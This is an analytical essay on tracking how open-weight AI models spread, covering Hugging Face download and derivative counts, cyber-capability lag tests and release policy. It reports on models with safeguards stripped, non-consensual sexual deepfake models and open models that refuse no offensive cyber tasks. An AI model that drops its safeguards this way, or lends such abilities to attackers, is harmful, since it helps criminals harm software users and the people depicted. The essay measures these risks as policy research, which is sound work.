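Registers take little work to compile. Cottier's whole project took about 500 hours, including interviews or correspondence with around 30 experts. A register can also be easy to check. Cottier linked cells in his database to their sources, so readers can often look up a figure they doubt. The risk index omits the names of its tools, but another team could still apply its method to tools of their own choosing.

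They also record the date after which nobody can take a model back. Because a release is permanent, the stock of open models is simpler to count than a stock of tanks, with no losses or retirements to subtract:

*open models at year's end = open models at the start + new releases*

A register should therefore keep listing a model even after hosting sites delete it or people stop using it.

A register has to keep up with new releases, but neither project was designed to do so. Cottier had no firm plans to maintain his database. The risk index was a snapshot of a field in which almost as many tools appeared in 2023–24 as in the previous four years combined, according to Chan and colleagues. Most of the 57 shortlisted tools were less than 18 months old when the team did its research.

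RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a planned successor that would update continuously. Automated searches would eventually look for new tools, a language model would help screen their technical descriptions, and experts would review the tools that seemed most important. Developers would get a calculator for estimating the risk of their own tools. RAND intends to publish summaries on an open website but give the detailed assessments only to trusted governments, so most readers would still have to trust the ratings without seeing the assessments behind them.

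## Downloads and modified copies of open models

Download counts on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, don't measure how many people have a model. One of the highest counts is for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that helps software search through text. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the site's own figures, reports 1.55 billion downloads of it in seven months. Hugging Face had about 13 million users in 2025, so that is roughly 120 downloads per user.

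### What Hugging Face counts as a download

Each model on Hugging Face is a folder of files, and the weights of a large model may fill dozens of them. To avoid counting one model dozens of times, the site counts requests for a particular file. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that this is normally a small file containing the model's settings, though the choice depends on the software the model works with. Every request for that file adds one to the counter, even if the request is only for details about the file, so the counter can rise without anyone receiving the weights.

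A different rule applies to GGUF, a format for running compressed models on ordinary computers. Each file downloaded counts separately, so someone who copies a folder holding ten versions of a model at different levels of compression adds ten downloads.

Hugging Face counts dataset downloads more strictly than model downloads. For datasets, it treats everything that one internet address fetches within five minutes as a single download, according to *Datasets Download Stats*. It has no such rule for models, so repeated requests all count.

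Many of those requests are automated. Programmers often set up software to test itself after every change, and the test may request a model each time. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, give the example of vLLM, a program for running models whose tests automatically download OPT-125M. Hardly anyone now has a real use for OPT-125M, a much smaller version of the OPT-175B model that Meta offered to researchers in 2022. AI agents that write software are a newer source of requests, and Hugging Face has begun to publish monthly figures on them.

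Other habits make the count too low. Hugging Face notes that its software keeps downloaded files on the user's computer, so the user does not have to download them again. A company can copy the weights from one machine to a thousand others, and a cloud provider can serve all its customers from its own copy. People also get models from other sites, such as China's ModelScope, or from each other. A company that runs a model for a million customers might therefore produce one download a month, while an automatic test that requests the same model 50 times a day produces 1,500.

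Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face lists further complications in *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, including VPNs, rented computers without a fixed address, and the removal of spam downloads. Users in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* noticed that some models' all-time totals had gone down. Hugging Face may have been removing spam or correcting an error, but outsiders could not tell which.

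### How far Chinese models lead

Longpre and colleagues reduced this noise by using Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day, and leaving out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Chinese models accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads of models created in the last year of that period, and American models for 15.8 per cent.

Other measurements put China's share much higher. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* draws on the same research project, but apparently uses its public dashboard, which relies on Hugging Face's ordinary counters. *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* (Praas, Balland and Ríos, 2025) counted 2025 downloads made within a year of each model's release. Hugging Face (2026) published its own figure in March. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted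 downloads of about 1,500 language models from November 2023 to March 2026, leaving out search models such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

| Source | Downloads counted | China (%) | United States (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | New models, year to August 2025, repeats removed | 17.1 | 15.8 |
| The Decoder | Popular new models, 2025 | 44.2 | 27.9 |
| Praas and colleagues | Recent models, 2025 | over 45 | not given |
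| Hugging Face | All models, year to March 2026 | 41 | not given |
| Lambert and Brand | Language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56 | 35 |

Much of the difference comes from models that are not assigned to a country. Longpre and colleagues assigned 33.8 per cent of recent downloads to individual users and another 23.8 per cent to international or online groups. Excluding both categories raises China's share to 40 per cent and America's to 37 per cent. Lambert and Brand chose models from organisations in China, the United States and Europe, so their data include neither category.

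Many of the online groups mainly repackage other people's models. Longpre and colleagues found that three of them accounted for over 22 per cent of recent downloads. If one of these groups compresses a Chinese model and a million people download the result, a statistician can credit the downloads to either the group or the Chinese developer, just as one can credit a weapon made under licence to its maker or its designer. Longpre and colleagues used both methods, for different purposes.

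China's lead was narrow in the most careful of these measurements, and a slightly different rule might have reversed it. The lead is now much harder to attribute to the choice of rule. In Lambert and Brand's data, American models had 177 million cumulative downloads in March 2025 and Chinese models had 97 million. A year later, American models had 723 million and Chinese models had 1.15 billion.

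The size of the lead is still doubtful because most of it comes from Alibaba's Qwen models. The most popular of these are small, and small models attract the most automated requests. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had as many downloads as all the models from six rival developers combined, including OpenAI and Mistral. Companies' own claims are even less reliable. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that its models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, but outsiders can check only the part of this global total that came through Hugging Face.

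### Where the users are

All these percentages are based on where developers have their headquarters, not where users live. Writers easily confuse the two. The Decoder reports that over 44 per cent of downloads "come from China", which wrongly suggests that Chinese users made them. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), describes 63 per cent of the derivative models published in September 2025 as Chinese, but its own chart shows that they were derivatives *of* Chinese models. Programmers in any country could have made them.

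Hugging Face does not offer downloads by region, as a reader of Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, learned after asking how many Americans were downloading Chinese models. The company must have some regional data, since it reports that people typically use models most in the regions where they were developed. But even a full list of downloaders' IP addresses would often give the wrong country. An engineer in Lagos who rents a server in Virginia would appear to be in the United States, as would a hacker abroad who uses an American VPN.

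### American companies with Chinese models

Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that no central source has complete information on how open models spread, because people can run them on any sufficiently powerful computer. The *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), by the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee, finds that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use is hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

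The committees based their case on three companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that all three briefed the investigators. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company's assistant and its guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run.

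Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures would not include either company. Download counts would be little better, because Airbnb could have downloaded each model once and kept it. A single download from months earlier could then account for 80,000 exchanges a day.

Three companies are too few to show how common this is, and the two committee chairmen, both Republicans, want the country to develop American alternatives. But the companies' answers are valuable evidence because they come from the recipients, who normally report nothing. One group of the committees' recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". Asking companies directly is probably the only way to find out which models they run, though this will work for delivery companies and not for criminals.

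### Tracing a model's descendants

Publishing a modified copy of a model leaves a better trace than downloading the model. On Hugging Face, uploaders can name the original model in a standard field, and researchers use these declarations to assemble family trees of models.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used methods from evolutionary biology to study family relationships among 1.86 million models. They treated details in the models' descriptions, such as licences and languages, as inherited traits. Related models resembled each other, but two models with the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent, because people altered models quickly and in similar directions. Descriptions became shorter and relied more on templates. Models that handled several languages tended to have English-only descendants.

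Modified copies tended to have looser licences than the models they were made from, often in violation of the parent model's terms. A developer who prohibits certain uses of a model can't expect the prohibition to remain in place after several generations of copying. Russia had a similar problem with manufacturers who copied Kalashnikov rifles without keeping to its licence terms.

The number of descendants depends heavily on the rule for counting them. These figures for Qwen all date from 2026:

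- Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, gives more than 100,000 derivatives in March and treats them as evidence of China's growing influence.
- Hugging Face gives more than 113,000 in the same month, or over 200,000 if one includes every model with a Qwen tag.
- Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August figure of 151,448, with another 180 to 210 appearing every day.
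- Alibaba told Fortune in August that there were more than 300,000.

The trees also depend on people naming the right parent, and someone who has broken a licence or removed a model's safeguards may not want to. Longpre and colleagues found that Hugging Face's records often lacked this kind of information. They paid annotators to look it up for 2,875 of the most popular models, but doing so for all 3 million or so would be impractical.

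Even a correct family tree shows only where a model's weights came from. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026. DeepSeek made it by training a Qwen model on the outputs of its own, much stronger model, R1. The tree shows it as a descendant of Qwen and omits R1, the source of its improved reasoning. Anyone tracing how a dangerous ability spread would want to know about R1.

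### Four hundred copies and nothing new

Suppose a company publishes a model with 8 billion weights that is good at conversation but useless to an attacker. Over the next few months, other people publish these derivatives:

| Entries on the site | Number |
|---|---|
| Original model | 1 |
| Compressed versions: 15 people, 8 levels of compression each | 120 |
| Small fine-tunes, for tasks such as answering customers or summarising recipes | 160 |
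| Compressed versions of the fine-tunes | 120 |
| **Total** | **401** |

The model now has 400 derivatives, and none of them can do anything dangerous that the original could not. If a program checks every entry once a day, the original and its derivatives will together record 401 × 30 = 12,030 downloads a month, even if nobody uses them.

The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to the GGUF format, of which Qwen itself published only 54. If Hugging Face's total for August includes all of these conversions, they make up about 19 per cent of Qwen's derivatives. Lambert and Brand exclude such conversions when they count derivatives, along with any model that has five downloads or fewer. Both rules seem sensible for measuring influence. Despite these exclusions, Lambert and Brand attribute an odd result in June 2024 to spam.

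A compressed version can still help spread a capability, because more people can run it. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, too much for the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100. At 4 bits it takes up 35 gigabytes and fits easily. The first good compressed version of a dangerous model might therefore add many possible users, but the next hundred would add very few.

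Small fine-tunes are not always harmless either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often fail to detect this. A count of derivatives cannot show which ones have weakened safeguards.

### Copies with the safeguards removed

Suppose one model has 400 derivatives made for customer service and another has only three derivatives. The second model is good at breaking into computers, and one of its derivatives no longer refuses to do it. A ranking by number of derivatives would still put the first model far ahead.

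*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) contains the fullest count of open models altered to weaken or remove their safeguards. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories of these models and tested 20 of the models on harmful requests. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0 per cent of the requests, compared with 19.2 per cent for unaltered models.

The 8,608 altered models are less than half a per cent of the models on Hugging Face, but neither the count nor the percentage is a good measure of the danger. More than half of the altered models were in the GGUF format, so many are probably the same models in different packaging. The test also measures compliance rather than ability, so a weak model that agrees to help with a cyberattack will do as well as a strong one, even if its instructions are useless. A better count would include only distinct altered models above some level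 of tested ability. It would be much smaller, and a single addition could be important.

Deepfakes are different because the number of copies is itself informative. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found almost 35,000 altered image models that could produce pictures of identifiable people. Of these, 96 per cent targeted women, and many of the descriptions indicated that the models were meant for making sexual images without consent. The targets ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

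Each of these models typically imitates one person, so another model often means another victim. The study's other main figure, almost 15 million downloads since November 2022, is harder to interpret because one download can lead to no images or to thousands. Most of the models were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, so a count limited to Hugging Face would have missed most of them.

### Popularity, influence and dangerous users

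Download counts are most useful for tracking one kind of model over time. If automated requests inflate the figures by the same proportion every year, the growth rate is correct even though the totals are too high. SIPRI's figures are more reliable for trends than for close rankings for a similar reason. However, the assumption of constant inflation is becoming less reliable because AI agents are making a growing number of requests.

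Comparing different models requires an adjustment for size. Lambert and Brand point out that a model with 1.5 billion weights routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, simply because it is cheaper to run and programmers use it more in tests. They therefore compare each model with others of similar size and age:

*relative adoption = a model's downloads after a given number of days ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age*

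By May 2026, the tiny Qwen3-0.6B had 108 million downloads and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million. But 180 days after its release, gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model of its size, which makes it, by that measure, one of the most successful open models ever released. DeepSeek V3.2 was much better known than most releases, but it never matched the downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size group.

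The number of derivatives is good evidence of a base model's influence if the same counting rule applies throughout. Lambert and Brand found that the share of new derivatives based on a Chinese model rose from 10 per cent in November 2023 to 70 per cent in February 2026. No plausible error in the declared base models would reverse that trend. Derivatives also matter for safety because a hidden flaw in a popular base model could pass to thousands of models whose users have never heard of the original.

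Counts of downloads and modified copies cannot show how many dangerous people have a capable model. According to The AI Wire, models with under 1 billion weights account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads, and models with over 100 billion account for 1 per cent. The open models best able to help an attacker are mostly among the largest, so their downloads barely affect the total. Özcan and colleagues found that even among the ten most downloaded text-generating models, the largest was about 400 times the size of the smallest.

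Looking at a single large model helps only a little in estimating the number of potential attackers. The 8-bit version of GLM-5, a predecessor of GLM-5.3, had 7.9 million downloads by May 2026. If these came from between 50,000 and 2 million people, and between one in a million and one in 10,000 of them wanted to carry out a serious attack, the expected number of attackers would be between 0.05 and 200. A more accurate download counter would narrow the range for the number of people but not for the share who want to attack, and it would still miss an attacker who got the model from a friend.

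## Tests of how far open models lag behind closed ones

Testing models is a more direct way to track the spread of a capability. Researchers give the same tasks to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and to several closed models, then see which closed models did about as well. If an open model released in June performs like the best closed model of the previous February, the capability took about four months to spread from one company's servers to anyone with enough hardware. This interval is called the capability lag. Measuring it doesn't require export records or download counts, and uploading many copies of the same model doesn't distort it.

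### The British cyber tests

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper covers the open-weight models DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released that June.

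The first test consisted of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a weakness in a program or breaking a code. AISI left out 26 of its 96 tasks so that it could compare the results with those of older models. Eighteen of the tasks used need a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

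At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. A model had to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been one of the best closed models at cyber tasks.

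AISI concludes that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 fits the new range, but V4-Pro's lag on the network attack must have been more than 7 months. The lag has probably shrunk, though the two ranges overlap and the newer one is based on only two models.

AISI treats the network attack as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. When a model stalls, the result does not show whether it lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The networks also had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It tested only cyber abilities, so the results may not apply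 to biology or other fields.

The open models were also much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices:

| Work | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |
| One full-length run of the network attack | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 |

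AISI gave each model the same number of tokens, not the same spending budget. An attacker could buy about 70 runs of V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help if V4-Pro sometimes succeeded by chance, but not if it always stalled at the same step.

### How Epoch AI puts models on one scale

AISI could compare its models directly because they all did the same tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's general measure of ability, has to compare models that took different tests. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, describe its method as an item-response model, a type of model that exam boards also use. It gives each AI model an ability and each test a difficulty. In the usual form:

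*expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))*

Here *s* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer looks for the abilities, difficulties and values of *s* that best fit all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link their tests. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

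For example, suppose *s* is 0.2 and a test has a difficulty of 150. A model with an ability of 150 should score 50 per cent and one with an ability of 158 should score 83 per cent. On a test with a difficulty of 130, they should score 98.2 and 99.6 per cent. An old, easy test can therefore make two models look almost equal when a harder one would separate them clearly.

SIPRI also starts with a few reference items and rates everything else by comparison with them. But SIPRI's staff match weapons by their characteristics and do not publish their reasoning, whereas Epoch AI matches models by their results, using a published method. Unlike TIVs, ECI scores cannot be added together, so two models that each score 75 are no substitute for one that scores 150.

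Scores can change when Epoch AI adds new results, so mixing editions is risky, as it is with SIPRI's data. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.2 in Epoch AI's table from October 2025 and 147.3 in the one from May 2026, while GPT-5 stayed at 150, so the difference between them fell from about 6 points to under 3. Epoch AI put the average gap between open and closed models at 7 points in October and 8 in May, but the change in the scale makes it hard to tell whether the gap really grew.

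To calculate the lag, Epoch AI found the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It then found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of them. If Epoch AI had required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months. Individual scores are quite uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, with a confidence interval of 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the 156.2 scored by Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model released four days earlier.

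### Why the estimates differ

Later estimates of the lag range from two to seven months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that keeps scores comparable over time. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model on that date, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

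| Source | Test | Open model | Lag counted up to | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Its release in June 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Its release in June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General index | Best available each day | Average for January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
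| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Its release on 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The last two rows describe the same model. After an open model comes out, the lag grows by one day every day until a better one replaces it. If each new open leader arrives with the same lag, then:

*average lag = lag at release + half the time between releases*

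With a lag of 64 days at release and a new leader every 60 days, the average lag would be 94 days. This explains part of the difference between the two cyber estimates. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so its lag at release would have been about two months shorter than the 6–7 months that Epoch AI measured in October. That shorter lag would be within AISI's range for GLM-5.2.

The choice of test matters at least as much. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* used a general index from Artificial Analysis to measure the lag of the two models that AISI tested. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind and V4-Pro was 2.2 months behind, so both lagged less in general ability than in hacking.

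The difference was larger for Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K3. It scored 57 on the general index, close behind the leading closed models' 60 and 59, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then tested its cyber abilities together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives these results:

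| | Leading American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for turning 41 known software flaws into attacks | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that gave the model full control of the target | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in the 32-step network attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, so it could carry out the attack, but not reliably. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot AI may have trained the model on the outputs of a Claude model (distillation), which would contain little about hacking because Anthropic's filters block such requests. This would explain the low success rate, but the test results do not show how Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3.

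Developers can also tune their models to score highly on well-known tests. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. It concluded that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from hosting mistakes. People who run private tests often use an outside company to host Chinese models, to keep the questions secret, and the host's mistakes can make a model perform worse than it should.

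Testers' effort can also favour one side. In the Kimi K3 test, the two institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to find out the most those models could do. That is the right way to measure the technical gap, but an outside attacker gets those models with the safeguards on, and may therefore find an open model that agrees to everything more useful than a better closed one that refuses.

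Finally, researchers have to decide which closed models to include. Epoch AI's cyber index includes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected organisations, whereas Raschka counts only publicly available models. Both Raschka and Epoch AI acknowledge that companies may have stronger unreleased models. The lag behind the best existing model is therefore probably longer than any of these estimates.

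Measuring the lag involves so many choices that a trend in one index is a poor basis for a forecast. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended a line through one general index and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin did not take this very seriously, because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. Raschka's figure for the lag on 3 December was 93 days.

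### A shorter lag and a wider gap

A shorter lag in months does not necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability, because closed models may be improving faster than before. One way to express ability is the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. If closed models improve at a steady rate, then:

*closed model's task length ÷ open model's task length = 2^(lag ÷ time closed models take to double)*

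Here is an invented example:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Time closed models take to double their task length | 8 months | 3 months |
| Lag | 8 months | 6 months |
| Longest tasks for the best closed model | 8 hours | 64 hours |
| Longest tasks for the best open model | 4 hours | 16 hours |
| Ratio | 2 | 4 |

The lag has fallen by a quarter, but the closed model can now handle tasks four times as long as the open model can, up from twice as long. The difference in task length has grown from 4 hours to 48.

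Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) applies this kind of measure to data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. It estimates that open models lag by about 4.4 months, and that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. The formula gives a ratio of 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or 1.74, so the best closed model can handle tasks about three-quarters longer than the best open one can. Open models are catching up in these data, and would match closed ones in about 11 months if both growth rates continued.

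Cyber abilities seem to have followed the opposite pattern in 2026, closer to the invented example. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched in AISI's tests dated from November 2025 and February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 could therefore be only four to seven months behind by date but score less than a third as much as the leading American models at turning software flaws into attacks. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match those jumps as quickly.

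### Fixed levels and relative leads

Whether the lag or the gap matters more depends on the danger. If an open model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, it hardly matters that a closed model knows more biology, so the important date is when the first open model reaches that level. Biology has had less public testing than cyber, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI that put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks that could also serve harmful ends.

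A relative lead matters more when attackers and defenders compete directly. A bank can fix flaws first if its model finds them faster than the attackers' model does. If both models improve by the same amount, the bank may be no worse off.

Fogelson and colleagues show that the choice of measure can decide in advance whether such a lead appears to last. They compare a leading developer, which spends more on computing power every year, with a smaller one, whose spending stays constant. Better hardware and algorithms help both, but the leader's effective computing power grows faster:

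*gap after t years = P(bᵗ × C) − P(aᵗ × C)*

*P* is performance at a given amount of computing power, *C* is the amount both developers start with, and *b* and *a* are the yearly growth factors of the leader and the follower. If performance has an upper limit, such as 100 per cent on a test, both developers approach it and the gap eventually shrinks to nothing. If performance has no limit, the gap usually lasts, unless performance grows extremely slowly with computing power (more slowly than the logarithm of its logarithm).

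The two kinds of measure can describe the same models. Someone who asks single questions of the models that score 98.2 and 99.6 per cent on an easy test will barely notice a difference. But if those scores are the models' chances of completing each step of a 32-step attack, the weaker model will finish 56 per cent of the time and the stronger one 88 per cent. Fogelson and colleagues give a similar example of two software engineers. One wants fewer mistakes on short tasks and will eventually be content with a cheap model. The other wants the AI to take on ever longer tasks and will always want the best model.

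This result is a useful warning about tests but not a forecast for open models, because open developers have changing budgets and can learn from closed models' outputs. It also concerns the very long run, whereas the practical question is usually about the next year.

GLM-5.3 set off a dispute over whether it means much when an open model crosses a particular level. In early autumn 2026, Lambert argued that it had reached the level of Mythos Preview "by all measures", yet there was little public evidence of serious harm more than a month after Z.ai released the weights. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open in April. Others had predicted far worse, including the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos Preview.

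After the rush of software vulnerabilities in October, Lambert mostly stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it and that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word. He still expected difficult and expensive security work, not a collapse. He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. A criminal with a working attack on a web browser, for instance, still has to get people to visit the website that carries it.

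There are two problems with using GLM-5.3 to judge what an open Mythos Preview would have done. First, GLM-5.3 may be less capable. Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index and Mythos Preview scored 165, though some scores on the index come from only a few tests. Second, defenders had several months to prepare for GLM-5.3. If they used the time well, a fairly quiet release in August would be expected, and it is little evidence of what an open Mythos Preview would have done in April.

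### Using the lag to prepare

In 2025, Helen Toner of CSET argued that trying to stop the spread of AI capabilities permanently would fail, because reaching any given level keeps getting cheaper. But there is usually a delay between the first model with a dangerous capability and the time when almost anyone can get one. She called this delay an adaptation buffer and wanted governments and companies to use it to strengthen their defences. On this view, the first closed model to reach a dangerous level serves as an early warning.

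According to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after announcing the model, Anthropic reported that comparable open models had arrived. Anthropic has an obvious interest in showing that its restricted release was worthwhile, but 10,000 vulnerabilities is a substantial result even if many were minor.

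But finding a flaw protects users only once someone has written a fix and users have installed it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, call the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers the patch gap. During that time, the fix can make users less safe because it shows attackers where the flaw is. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox relied on published fixes in this way. Defenders who use the lag between closed and open models to publish thousands of fixes therefore also need to get them to users quickly.

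The lag is also hard to plan around, because nobody knows its length until it is over. Five months may be enough to update a web browser but not to replace the software in a hospital or a power station. Defences against biological weapons, such as new vaccines, could easily take longer. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious actors.

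A developer can also try to lengthen the lag by withholding its model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that this may delay the wrong people. A state agency or an organised criminal group may be able to steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or find a foreign substitute, while a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may have to wait.

Commey's model assumes that each group has a constant chance of getting a substitute at any moment. In its baseline, sophisticated attackers take just over a year on average and ordinary defenders about 17 months. An immediate open release helps only those who would not have found a substitute by then anyway:

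*extra chance of having the capability after t years = e^(−rate × t)*

The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for the sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for the defenders. After one year, release therefore adds 39 percentage points to the attackers' chance of having the capability and 50 points to the defenders', so defenders gain more if the capability is equally useful to both.

That does not make release the better policy. Petty criminals have almost no other way to get such a model, so release could add close to 100 percentage points to their chances of getting one. Nobody can take the weights back if something goes wrong. Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for chosen defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Each is best under some assumptions, and how often each is best depends heavily on the range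 of values one considers plausible.

The model is more useful for showing what a head start requires. Chosen defenders benefit fully only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey's assumptions imply:

*chance of a head start = d ÷ (d + r) × (1 − e^(−(d + r) × window))*

Here *d* is the rate at which defenders finish their work, *r* is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute, and the window is the time until public release. We can use the ends of AISI's 4-to-7-month range as the window, keep the baseline rate for attackers and try two speeds for defenders:

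| Defenders' average time to finish | 4-month window | 7-month window |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 65% | 76% |
| 12 months | 25% | 35% |

Three extra months of secrecy add about 10 percentage points, while cutting the time defenders need from a year to three months adds at least 40. If these rates are even roughly right, helping defenders work faster is much more valuable than keeping the secret slightly longer.

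The tests of open models also point to a weakness in Commey's model. It assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, so it rules out events that affect everyone at once. But when Z.ai publishes a model, both groups can download it on the same day. If substitutes arrive within four to seven months, Commey's baseline waiting times of a year or more also look too long, at least for people with the skill and hardware to use the substitutes. When open models follow closed ones this quickly, one company's decision to withhold a model will make less difference to either group.

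### The same model in different hands

A test result describes a model under the conditions the testers chose, and an attacker may have better tools. The defence consultancy Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model alone substantially understates the risk, because real attackers combine it with other software and let it act by itself. Booz Allen sells cyber security services, so it has a reason to stress the threat, but AISI acknowledged that it had not tried to get the most out of the open models.

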